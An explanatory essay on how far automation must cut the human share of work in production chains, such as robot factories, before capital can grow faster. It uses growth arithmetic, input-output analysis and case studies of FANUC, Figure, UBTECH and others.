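# Partly automated production chains: how small the human share must become before physical capital grows faster

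## Why workers limit the growth of factories and machines

A production chain is the series of steps that leads to a finished good, from mining through materials, parts and assembly to transport and upkeep. In a partly automated chain, machines do some of the steps and people do the others, as in almost all of modern industry. Chains that make machines can use their own products to expand. Robots can help build robots, and excavators can dig the ore for more excavators. But as long as some steps need people, a second chain needs a second set of workers, and factories can't produce workers. The question is how small the human share of the work must become before the supply of people stops holding back the growth of physical capital, meaning the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure that a society uses to produce things.

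The American company Figure builds humanoid robots in a factory called BotQ and plans to have them do part of the work there. Figure's *BotQ* describes a first production line that can make up to 12,000 robots a year. Engineers chose a few steps to automate early. A machine greases the motor gearboxes because it controls the amount and position of the grease better than a worker with a grease gun does. A robot picks up, scans and tests the battery cells because it is far faster than a person. Humanoids are to carry goods between stations and help with assembly. People do other steps, and the company calls the mixture a "hybrid workforce". Figure later reported that the factory had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, with more than 150 workstations, more than 50 inspection points and hundreds of suppliers.

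Suppose Figure wants a second BotQ. It can buy the machines, and perhaps one day make many of them itself, but it also has to find a second crew for the manual steps. Its suppliers need more people too, all the way back to the mines. The crew would be smaller if robots did more of the work. The human share is the human work still needed per unit of output, as a fraction of the amount needed before automation. If machines took over half of all the human work behind each robot, the human share would be 0.5, and the same people could produce twice as many robots before they were fully occupied again.

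### How the stock of machines grows

Part of what an economy makes each year consists of capital goods: new machines, buildings and equipment, which either add to physical capital or replace what has worn out. Investment is the spending on these goods. People and governments consume the rest. One line of arithmetic links the two uses of output to growth:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here K is the amount of physical capital and t is time in years, so dK/dt is the yearly change in capital. Y is yearly output, s is the fraction of output that goes into investment, and δ (delta) is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out or goes out of date each year. The stock grows only while new investment, sY, exceeds these losses, δK.

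Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − δ. Capital therefore grows faster if people reinvest more, if each unit of capital yields more output, or if machines last longer. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by this growth rate, so a stock that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years.

Workers enter the equation only indirectly, through Y, because how much a given stock of machines produces depends on how many people there are to run it.

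### Extra machines, same workforce

If capital doubles while the workforce stays fixed, output less than doubles, so output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls and capital grows more slowly. The first extra machines go to workers who badly lacked them, later ones save only a few minutes, and eventually new machines stand idle because no one is free to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

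Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital and produces 100 units of output a year. If it invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, then 15 of the 20 units it invests only replace what wore out. Wear therefore uses up 15% of output. The American figure was close to that in 2023, at 16.7% of gross domestic income, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* series.

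The example also needs a rule for how output responds to capital. A common rule in growth theory uses the share of all income that goes to the owners of capital, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts at around a quarter. Under that rule, output rises with the fourth root of capital, so doubling capital raises output by only about 19%.

| Capital | Output | Investment | Wear | Yearly change in capital |
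|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| 440 | 110 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 600 | 119 | 24 | 30 | −6 |

Growth slows to a stop at about 440 units. An economy given 600 units could not maintain them all, and the stock would shrink back toward 440.

Real economies have not stalled like this, because their workforces grew and their methods improved, which let them produce more with the same machines. Capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but because capital receives only a quarter of income, accumulation alone explains only a minor part of the rise in incomes, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Greater efficiency explains most of the rise. Machines took over many manufacturing tasks in that time, but people were still needed to work alongside them, so as the stock of machines grew, there were still too few workers for it.

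The returns to adding machines fall more sharply when machines are worse at replacing workers. At one extreme, machines and workers are needed in fixed proportions, so extra machines are useless without a matching amount of labour. For example, if every crane needs its own operator, a firm with one operator cannot lift more by buying a second crane.

More often, substitution is partial. Better equipment lets the same people make more, though each further improvement helps less. At Figure, for example, some parts used to spend over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine, and steel moulds now produce them in under 20 seconds. The moulds are expensive up front, but each hour of work yields far more parts. People still have to look after the moulding machines, so buying more of them would not remove the need for workers. The worked example above assumes a moderate degree of such substitution.

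When substitution is easy, a machine can take over the whole job, and one more machine is about as useful as one more worker. The robot that tests battery cells comes close to this for its own task. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under fixed proportions.

A single factory can contain all of these cases, so it is risky to judge a chain by its most automated step. If one task is hard to automate and nothing can replace it, that task may limit total output however much the machines do elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such a bottleneck task a "weak link" in *Past Automation and Future A.I* and argue that weak links slow the gains from automation.

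Machinery can sit idle for lack of buyers as well as lack of workers. UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 where robots load and move goods alongside human staff. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the line can finish a robot every ten minutes, and the company plans a capacity of a little over 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, less than one eight-hour shift provides in a normal working year. Running day and night, the same line could in principle make more than 50,000 a year. UBTECH would need staff or robots for the extra shifts, and it would also need buyers. Orders look like the tighter limit for now, since the company sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

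### Why rich economies consume most of what they make

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) examines what would happen to industry if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Official figures support this. Private fixed investment, which excludes government investment, was 17.7% of US gross domestic product in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* series. The average investment rate across the rich countries of the OECD was 22.6% in 2024.

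About 77 cents of every dollar invested in the United States in 2025 replaced capital that had worn out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts wear on fixed capital that year at $5,065 billion in its *Consumption of Fixed Capital* series, and investment beyond replacement at $1,503 billion in its *Net domestic investment* series. The replacement share is higher for equipment because machines wear out faster than buildings. Poleg calculates in *How Much Investment Expands the Capital Base?* that only 13.6% of US equipment investment in 2024 added to the stock, compared with 32.4% for structures.

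Binder argues that more factories would be of little use because nobody is free to run them, and the equipment they made would lack operators too. The worked example suggests that this is a strong limit. If that economy doubled its investment share from 20% to 40%, its capital would eventually settle at about 1,110 units instead of 440, two and a half times as much, but output would rise by only about a quarter, from 110 to 139. Because so much of that output would go into replacing machines, consumption would fall permanently from 88 units a year to 83, after decades in which people had also consumed less.

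The four-fifths share is not fixed, however. The ITIF (2026), an American think tank, estimates that in 2024 China invested 31% of its gross domestic product in productive capital, which includes software and research but not housing, while the United States invested 17%. China plausibly invests more partly because an extra machine is worth more where workers have less equipment, but government policy and saving habits also matter. A shortage of workers therefore explains why the reward for investing falls in a well-equipped economy, but it does not determine the exact share that people choose to invest.

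### What automation could change

Automation could lead to three quite different results, and it is easy to mistake one for another while it is under way.

The most modest possibility is a one-time rise in output. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, considers AI systems directing human manual workers before robots are good enough to replace them. It estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and organisations about three times, and that people leaving desk jobs could double the number of manual workers, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. The figure seems generous, because it assumes that ordinary firms everywhere could catch up with today's best ones. Such a gain eventually stops, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the worked example, doubling what a given set of workers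 and machines can produce raises both capital and output to about two and a half times their old resting level, where they stop growing.

Growth can speed up for a long time, though not permanently, if machines take over most of the tasks in a production chain and leave a few to people. Displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, so the chain can grow many times over before it runs short of workers. In Binder's example, if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This requires displaced workers to be able and willing to do the remaining tasks, and to live near where those tasks are done. For years, such an economy might look the same as one whose growth isn't limited by workers.

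Faster growth lasts only if output per unit of capital (Y/K) stops falling as the capital stock grows. That happens if machines can do every step, including making more machines. The growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate, then stays constant until land, energy or raw materials run short.

Even then, automation alone does not make growth fast. If the example economy kept its output at a third of its capital and went on investing 20% of that output, its capital would grow by a steady 1.7% a year, the same rate as at the start. Faster growth requires more reinvestment, which is now worthwhile because a shortage of workers no longer limits what new machines can produce. If the economy invested 80% of its output, capital would grow by about 22% a year and double in a little over three years. Binder, using detailed data on American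 industry, estimates a doubling time of about one year for an economy that reinvests everything. Better technology would speed up growth further. Forethought notes that a self-copying stock of robots grows at a constant rate if the robots stay the same, and at twice that rate if they become twice as easy to make.

How small the human share must be therefore depends on which of these results is wanted. Any reduction produces a one-time rise. For a temporary speed-up, the required share depends on how much growth is wanted. With a fixed workforce and no way around the remaining human tasks, a share of one-twentieth leaves room for a little over four doublings of output. For lasting faster growth, no fixed share above zero is small enough, but the share never has to reach zero as long as it keeps shrinking as fast as output grows. For example, if output doubles every three years, the human work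 in each unit of output would halve every three years.

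## How to measure the human share of a production chain

Calculating the human share requires knowing how many hours of work one unit of output takes now and how many it took before automation. Outsiders can rarely see either number, so they tend to rely on figures that are easier to find, such as the number of employees, the labour cost share (wages as a fraction of costs), the tasks that machines have taken over, or the number of machines each person supervises. These figures can give very different answers for the same factory.

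### Five measures of one factory

Suppose a factory assembles 1,000 robots a month with 100 workers, who each run one machine. After some years of automation, it assembles 4,000 a month with 80 workers, who each look after ten machines. People used to do all 20 of the factory's tasks, and machines now do ten of them. Hourly pay has risen from $30 to $45. Parts have become cheaper, so the full cost of a robot has fallen from $4,800 to $2,400. Everyone works 160 hours a month.

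| Measure | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of assembly work per robot | 16 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| Headcount | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Assembly wages as a share of cost | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |
| Tasks that people do | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Workers per machine | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Hours per robot correctly measures the human share of assembly, since the same people can now assemble five times as many robots. Headcount fell much less because the factory quadrupled its output. Dividing headcount by output would correct for that growth, but someone who works ten hours a week would still count the same as someone who works forty.

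The labour cost share also depends on pay and on the price of everything else the factory buys. If pay had risen to $90 an hour, wages would make up 11% of the cost of a robot, more than at the start, even though each robot still took only a fifth of the work. This could easily happen, because the few people who can do the remaining tasks may become expensive. Researchers often use wages anyway, because national accounts record them for every industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), for example, Binder works out what it would take to replace all workers with robots and computers, and assigns these to each industry in proportion to its labour share. An industry with high pay therefore gets more machines than one where people work the same hours for less. This probably has little effect on the paper's results, since robots and computers turn out to be a small part of total output.

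A count of tasks depends on how someone drew up the list. In the invented factory, the ten tasks that machines took over happened to fill most of the day. Many studies of automation use O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the work they involve. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, had language models split 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight each. They found the widest gap in exposure to AI between planning and design on one side and physical work with tools on the other. One listed task can include both. If a machine plans a repair and a person still has to carry it out, it is not obvious whether to count the task as automated.

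Exposure scores are also difficult to use because they rate how suitable a task is for automation, whether or not a machine already does it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks on features such as reliance on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. This ranking can help predict which work machines will take over first, but it doesn't measure hours of work.

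The ratio of people to machines understates the human share more than any other measure here. It gives a share of 0.1, because there is one person for every ten machines. The true figure is 0.2, because each machine now assembles only five robots a month, while a machine with its own operator assembled ten. If an outside firm also sends 20 technicians to keep the machines running, the human work per robot rises from 3.2 hours to 4, and the human share of assembly is 0.25.

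Hours per unit also has problems. Someone has to install and program the machines, and those hours should be counted toward the robots the line later makes. If the job takes 8,000 hours, it adds two hours to each robot if the factory changes its design after 4,000 robots, but less than five minutes if the line makes 100,000. Adding up hours also treats all workers as interchangeable, although a factory that is short of electricians gains little from a spare crane driver. The largest problem is that a factory can cut its own hours by buying parts it used to make, which only moves the work to a supplier.

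### The work behind a robot

Embodied labour is all the human work behind a good, including the work of suppliers and their suppliers. Suppose a robot embodies 60 units of labour, divided among five stages as in the first column of this table. The other columns show how much labour remains as machines completely take over more of the stages.

| Stage | At first | Assembly automated | Mining, materials and transport too | Parts too |
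|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Mining and materials | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Services and upkeep | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 38 | 13 |
| Human share | 1 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

Fully automating the assembly hall still leaves 83% of the human work needed to make robots. If the supply of workers is the only limit, the same people could then make 1.2 times as many robots. Automating the mines, smelters and trucks as well leaves 63% of the work, most of it in making parts, and the same people could make about 1.6 times as many robots.

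The human share of a chain is therefore the average of its stages' human shares, each weighted by the fraction of the original work that the stage accounted for. If the factory in the first example made this robot, cutting the human share of assembly from 1 to 0.2 would lower the human share of the whole chain only to 52/60, or 0.87. The company would have automated four-fifths of its assembly work, but its chain could grow by only 15%.

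Reaching one-twentieth would leave only 3 of the 60 units, but services and upkeep alone account for 13. Machines would therefore have to take over most of the work in every large stage, including services and upkeep.

### Adding up the whole chain

The table leaves out the labour that went into the new machines. People made them, using steel that other people made with other machines. Following these links one by one would never end, because steelmakers need machines and machine builders need steel. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, handles this circular dependence. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

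A chain with two products is enough to show the method. Building a machine takes 10 hours of direct work and 2 tonnes of steel. Making a tonne of steel takes 3 hours of direct work and wears out a tenth of a machine. The embodied labour of each product is its direct labour plus the embodied labour of whatever it uses up:

machine = 10 + 2 × steel

steel = 3 + 0.1 × machine

Substituting the second line into the first gives 20 hours of work for a machine and 5 for a tonne of steel. Following the suppliers round by round gives the same answer. The machine builders work 10 hours, and the steelmakers work 6 hours to make the 2 tonnes of steel they need. Making that steel wears out 0.2 machines, and replacing them takes another 2 hours of machine building plus 0.4 tonnes of steel, which takes 1.2 hours to make. The running total rises from 10 to 16, 18 and 19.2 hours, and approaches 20 as further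 rounds are added.

With hundreds of products, the calculation needs matrices, which are tables of numbers that one can add and multiply by fixed rules. Let l be the list of direct labour per unit of each product, and let A be a table in which each entry is the amount of one product that goes into a unit of another. If v is the list of embodied labour, then the two lines above become

v = l + vA

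Moving vA to the left gives v(I − A) = l, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Solving for v gives

v = l(I − A)⁻¹

The last factor, (I − A)⁻¹, is the Leontief inverse. It equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, where I stands for the product itself, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs into those inputs, and so on down the chain. Its entries are the total amounts the chain must make to deliver one unit to a customer. In the example, delivering one machine requires making 1.25 machines and 2.5 tonnes of steel, because the steelworks wear some machines out. This takes 12.5 hours of machine building and 7.5 hours of steelmaking, which again comes to 20 hours. The sum has a limit only if the chain uses up less than one machine for every machine it makes, since otherwise it has none left to deliver.

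Now suppose that machines take over all 10 hours of machine building. If the new assembly machines never wore out, the embodied labour of a machine would fall from 20 hours to 7.5. The saving would exceed 10 hours because the machines that wear out in the steelworks would also contain less human work. But if building each machine wears out 0.2 machines, people have to make the steel for the replacements, so the embodied labour is 10 hours and the human share is 0.5 instead of 0.375. Whether automating a step saves more or less than the hours people used to spend on it depends on how much machinery the new method uses up.

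Official input-output tables usually omit this effect. They count a new machine as an investment by the company that buys it, so A covers steel, electricity and other inputs that a factory uses up, but not the wear on its equipment. In the example, leaving out wear would give 16 hours per machine instead of 20. Binder's calculation adds a separate flow of replacements, with a different rate of wear for each type of asset.

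### What American statistics show for machinery

*Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (2019), from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, also tries to correct for wear. It starts from Bureau of Labor Statistics tables of the jobs behind each $1 million of final sales in an industry, then adds the jobs needed to replace worn-out buildings and equipment. The correction may be too large because it treats all of capital owners' earnings as spending on replacement, when some of them are profit. The table gives the results for several kinds of machinery and, for comparison, cars.

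| Industry | Jobs in the industry itself | Jobs at suppliers | Industry's own part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworking machinery | 4.36 | 4.70 | 48% |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 39% |
| Farm, construction and mining machinery | 1.87 | 4.64 | 29% |
| Engines, turbines and power transmission | 1.75 | 4.83 | 27% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 10% |

Car plants buy most of what goes into a car, so even if they ran without workers, about nine-tenths of the jobs involved in making a car would remain. Makers of metalworking machines do nearly half the work themselves. For a humanoid robot, the final manufacturer's share of the work could be at either end of this range, depending on how many of the parts the manufacturer makes in-house.

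The US Commerce Department uses the same approach to estimate how many American jobs depend on exports. *Jobs Supported by Exports Methodology* (Rasmussen, 2026) gives the formula as L = EW(I − BW)⁻¹, which is l(I − A)⁻¹ with an added matrix, W. E contains the number of jobs per dollar of output in each industry, and B contains the inputs per dollar of output. W assigns each product to the industries that make it, because some industries make several kinds of product. *Jobs Supported by Exports 2014* (Rasmussen, 2016) estimates that machinery exports supported 864,678 jobs, of which 303,898, or 35%, were in the machinery industry itself. That share fits the think tank's range, even though the department's formula leaves out wear.

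For manufactured exports as a whole, half of the jobs were in manufacturing, 47% were in services such as wholesale trade, transport and business services, and only 3% were in farming and mining. Unmanned mines would therefore remove few of the jobs behind American machinery, at least inside the United States. It is less clear how many of the service jobs a chain of machines would need, since some exist to find customers or handle accounts.

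These figures are less useful for tracking automation over time. *Jobs Supported by Exports 2023* (KurtzFreilich and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that $1 billion of American goods exports supported 10,062 jobs in 1999 and 3,533 in 2023. The ratio of the two, 0.35, is not a reliable measure of the remaining human share, because a billion dollars buys fewer goods when prices rise, so jobs per dollar can fall without any automation. If prices had risen by half, for instance, the jobs needed to produce a fixed quantity of goods would have fallen only to 0.53 of the 1999 level. The mix of exports also changed. And because the calculation excludes imported parts, a company that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one appears to need less labour.

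Even the definition of a job affects the count. The department used to count "persons engaged in production", but switched to counting full-time and part-time employees after the Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing the older series. Its total for 2014 is now 11.1 million export jobs, down from 11.6 million in the original release, though other revisions may explain part of the gap.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* would be a better basis for comparisons over time, because it includes tables in constant 2017 dollars, which remove the effect of general price changes. The Bureau withdrew the tables in February 2026 after finding an error in the underlying data. It planned to publish corrected tables with its next projections, which it released that August.

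All of these figures are averages for existing industry. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which produced the export estimates, has warned that such averages "should not be used as proxies for change". A factory with idle machines may fill an extra order with hardly any new staff, while a new factory needs people to build it. The warning matters even more for automation, because replacing workers with machines changes both the direct labour and the inputs in the formula. An old table can therefore show where the human work is today, but estimating how much would remain after automation requires new entries for every step that changes.

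### The tasks in an economy built to copy itself

To judge how hard a chain's labor would be to automate, we need to know what people do as well as how many hours they work. In 2026 Binder broke down the work by occupation for a hypothetical economy that puts its output into making more machines, buildings and materials. The American input-output tables show that construction, machinery, metals, electrical equipment and computers would dominate this economy. From these industries Binder derived the occupations it would need if people did the work. Waiters, doctors and teachers hardly appear, because a chain that only has to reproduce itself can do without them.

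Binder then used O\*NET to divide each occupation into detailed work activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them. More than half of the work was either unnecessary in such an economy or doable remotely. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. In heavy industry, most remote work is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination.

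Another 6% of the work consists of operating machines such as cars and cranes, where a person watches and steers but the machine supplies the force. Perception, which includes reading an instrument, measuring a part or judging an object's condition by eye, accounts for 8%. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work (roughly 17% of all work in this economy) takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a machine. Field work, done outdoors in changing conditions, makes up 32% of manual work (roughly 11% of all work), and maintenance and repair make up 18% (roughly 6% of all work). These categories overlap, since factory workers also fix machines and repair crews do a good deal of routine servicing.

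If these percentages matched hours of work, AI that did all the remote work would cut the human share to a little under 0.5, so the same workforce could support about twice the output. If machines also did the driving, operating and inspecting, the share would fall to about 0.33. Automating the manual factory work as well would leave only field work and repairs to people, a share of about 0.17, and the same workforce could then support about six times the output.

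The percentages are probably only a rough guide to hours. Binder weighted activities by the number of people who do them, so an activity that takes a thousand people five minutes a day can count as much as one that takes a thousand people all day. Binder also chose the category for each activity, and another researcher might well categorize some differently, especially when distinguishing between judging a part by eye and handling it. However, Schaal's separate scoring also places construction and maintenance among the work least exposed to AI.

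A larger uncertainty is that the breakdown assumes AI that can do essentially any remote job, which does not exist yet. Without such AI, people would still have to do much of the coordination and paperwork, so the human share would start falling from a much higher level.

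## Robots that make robots and their parts

Factory work should be the easiest manual work to automate, and robot makers have an added reason to try because they make the equipment themselves. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, machine tools and their electronic controllers, has worked on automating its own production for decades. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes a factory where robots loaded the machine tools and assembled servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints. More than forty years later, FANUC still needs people for some steps, and newer robot factories need people for many of the same steps.

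### Metal parts, motors and electronics

Many metal parts in a motor begin as castings. In FANUC's die-casting plant, robots cast the parts, take them out, bend them and remove the rough edges, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. Machine tools then cut parts to exact size.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how robots help make the parts of robot arms. Robots pick raw parts out of a jumble with a magnet or a suction gripper. The parts go to 13 groups of machinery, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, which run unattended for long hours. When a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping until someone arrives. A large robot then holds each part while a smaller one smooths its edges, so nobody has to clamp it in place. FANUC still finds visual inspection and screw inspection difficult to automate.

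*Direct input and output system*, an account based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, describes a FANUC system for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. A machine tool left alone stops when it runs out of metal, so the system depends on Mori's method of storing and delivering material. People still have to fill the store beforehand, repair whatever breaks and prepare the machines for the next kind of part. FANUC has started to automate some of this preparation too. According to its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines in its motor parts plant now supply the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip the metal in a lathe.

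Robots also need gearboxes and bearings, which most robot makers buy from specialist firms. Automatic grinding machines shape the gear teeth and bearing rings. Standard bearings sell in such large numbers that dedicated lines can assemble them with few workers, but precision gearboxes sell in much smaller numbers. People typically set up the grinders, replace worn grinding wheels and adjust gears that don't fit together closely enough.

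FANUC reports that robots do every step in assembling its servo amplifiers, which supply the motors with current. The robots mount the circuit boards, cooling fins and fans in the casing, then test the assembled amplifier. The chips on those boards come from a separate industry with its own factories and staff.

The steel cabinets that house robot controllers show how long full automation can take even for a simple product. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes four versions of the cabinet factory, opened in 2000, 2011, 2016 and 2022. Robots cut, bent, welded and painted the metal from the start, but the first version often stopped briefly because parts didn't move smoothly between machines. Engineers later changed the layout, added stores of half-finished parts between steps, gave the robots cameras and installed automatic checks on the welds. The latest version can make 40% more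 than the third, and FANUC aims to run it for long hours "with minimal staff".

### Assembly and wiring

After a FANUC robot is assembled, machines carry it to a test area and run it continuously before it is inspected. FANUC does not claim that robots do all of the assembly. In its machine tool factories, robots assemble the tool changers by themselves, but workers and robots together assemble the spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutting tools. Workers and robots also share the assembly of heavy parts for moulding machines.

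Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, uses robots with AI to assemble other robots in a plant that reached full operation in July 2026. These robots plan some of their own movements and try again when they fail. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026), retries raised the success rate in fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. If a product has 100 screws, a 99% success rate leaves an average of one bad screw per product, while 99.9% leaves one per ten products, so people have far fewer failures to deal with.

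Humanoids are harder to assemble than industrial arms because they pack more motors, sensors and cables into less space. At a plant in Foshan, China, a joint venture of Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision builds the arms, legs, torso and head at separate stations, where technicians work with automated equipment. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) reports that driverless carts bring the parts, but workers take them from the storage cabinets. At the end, technicians push each robot firmly to test its balance. Xpert.Digital, a business blog and a weaker source, adds that people wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into test rigs.

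Wiring is difficult to automate because wires are flexible. A wiring harness is a bundle of wires with connectors at the ends, made for a particular product. Machines can cut the wires, strip the ends and attach the metal contacts, because they handle one wire at a time, but a person still has to lay out the bundle and fit it. A robot holding a rigid part can calculate where the far end is, but a wire bends differently each time, and pulling on one branch of the harness moves the others. The cables in a robot also have to pass through narrow joints with enough slack to bend repeatedly without catching. Workers fitting them can feel when a cable snags or a connector clicks into place.

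Robots with cameras and touch sensors can do some of the work of fitting wiring harnesses, but harnesses differ between robot models, and few models sell enough units to pay for a specialized fitting machine. The lack of standard parts also makes automation harder. Li Deping, an AI researcher at Jinan University, told People's Daily Online that each humanoid model needs its own calibration of movement and force.

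Removing cables may be easier than teaching robots to fit them. FANUC switched to wireless devices in its newest cabinet factory to avoid cable trouble. Those cables belonged to the factory's own equipment, but designers can also reduce the cabling in a robot by placing electronics beside each motor, so that one cable serves several joints.

### Planned capacity and actual output

UBTECH describes its Liuzhou factory as "robots building robots". The company's own humanoids unload pallets, stack goods, load equipment and move materials, mostly before assembly begins. Final assembly uses robotic arms, driverless vehicles, turning worktables and powered lifting aids, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). A person usually guides a lifting aid, so people probably still do a good part of the assembly.

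The table compares the planned capacity of three humanoid makers with the production pace each has announced. The two figures are not always consistent, and neither shows how much of the work robots do. The Foshan pace comes from CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes opens* (2026).

| Factory | Planned yearly capacity | Announced pace | Hours needed at that pace |
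|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10,000 | One every 10 minutes | 1,670 |
| Leju and Dongfang Precision, Foshan | 10,000 | One every 30 minutes | 5,000 |
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 | One an hour | 12,000 |

Assuming each shift provides about 2,000 hours a year, UBTECH's plan fits into one daily shift, while the Foshan plant would need two and a half. Figure couldn't make 12,000 robots a year at its announced pace even if it ran day and night, because a year has only 8,760 hours. It would have to finish a robot about every 44 minutes, nonstop.

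Testing also limits output. UBTECH tests each robot for more than four hours, so a line that finishes six robots an hour needs room to test at least 24 at once. The labor required depends on how many robots one technician can watch. Testing adds about four hours of labor per robot if each technician watches one, and about ten minutes if one technician can watch all 24.

Actual sales are much lower than these capacities. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. It planned capacity for 5,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027, according to a company release carried in AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. The Liuzhou line would take about 154 hours, or 19 shifts, to make the 921 full-size robots UBTECH sold in the first half of 2026.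 The line opened only in September, so these sales don't measure its output. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in total in that half-year, but Gasgoo reports that fewer than 6% were full-size.

Tesla is at an earlier stage with its Optimus humanoid. It stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make room for Optimus production, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. How many robots Tesla can make there will depend on the equipment, parts and staff it adds.

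Established makers of industrial arms produce far more, though they don't fill their capacity either. When FANUC made its 750,000th robot, it was producing about 8,000 a month and could have made 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day. That is only about 1,500 a month, so the estimate probably refers to an earlier period or a single plant.

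### General-purpose robots on working lines

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots Now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year. Nearly all are arms and other machines that stay in one place or repeat a narrow set of movements. A general-purpose robot should be able to switch between jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. Carmakers have begun to try humanoids in this role, mostly to move parts.

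At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid made by Figure takes parts out of containers, puts them on a trolley and pulls the trolley away. BMW's vice-president for logistics, Ulrich Wieland, told the New York Times that such robots are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly, as Carscoops reported in August 2026. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the American company Apptronik for sorting and handling parts. Hyundai plans to have its robots arrange parts for human assembly workers.

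How much human work such a robot saves also depends on how often it fails and who deals with the failures. Suppose it succeeds in 95% of attempts. If a person needs five times as long to fix a failed attempt as to do the job by hand, a quarter of the original work remains. If the robot can notice the mistake and try again, as Yaskawa's robots do with screws, almost no human work may remain.

A robot's low speed affects cost more than it affects the human share of the work. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day does as much as one worker in an eight-hour shift. It may need more floor space and tie up more money, but it still frees the worker. Constant supervision would be a bigger problem for the human share, because an engineer who watches one robot all day works as many hours as the person the robot replaced.

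Some experts doubt that humanoids suit these jobs. Ben Armstrong, who directs a centre for industrial research at MIT, says they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Actual prices seem lower, though still high. UBTECH's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 averaged about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) per robot sold, which may include some services. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs, because its product chief, Sterling Anderson, thinks hands are useful in a factory but isn't sure that legs are.

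### Drexler's case for specialised machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, that humanoid robots would play a small part in high-volume production even if AI could control them well. Factories already break most of their work into simple repeated movements, and specialized machines do these faster and more cheaply than anything with general-purpose hands.

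In Drexler's example, a product takes 1,000 movements to make. A manufacturer could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one carry out the whole sequence, or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one movement. At one movement a second, both methods finish one product a second. If a simple device works ten times as fast as a robot and costs a hundredth as much, the chain finishes ten products a second and costs as much as ten robots. Each dollar spent on the chain then yields 1,000 times as much output as a dollar spent on robots.

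But the advantage depends on volume. A factory could buy ten general-purpose robots for the price of that chain, and they would finish 36 products an hour. A factory that needs no more than 36 an hour gains nothing from the special devices, and it can reprogram general-purpose robots when the product changes. The threshold stays the same for longer or shorter jobs, because extra movements require more robots and more devices in the same proportion.

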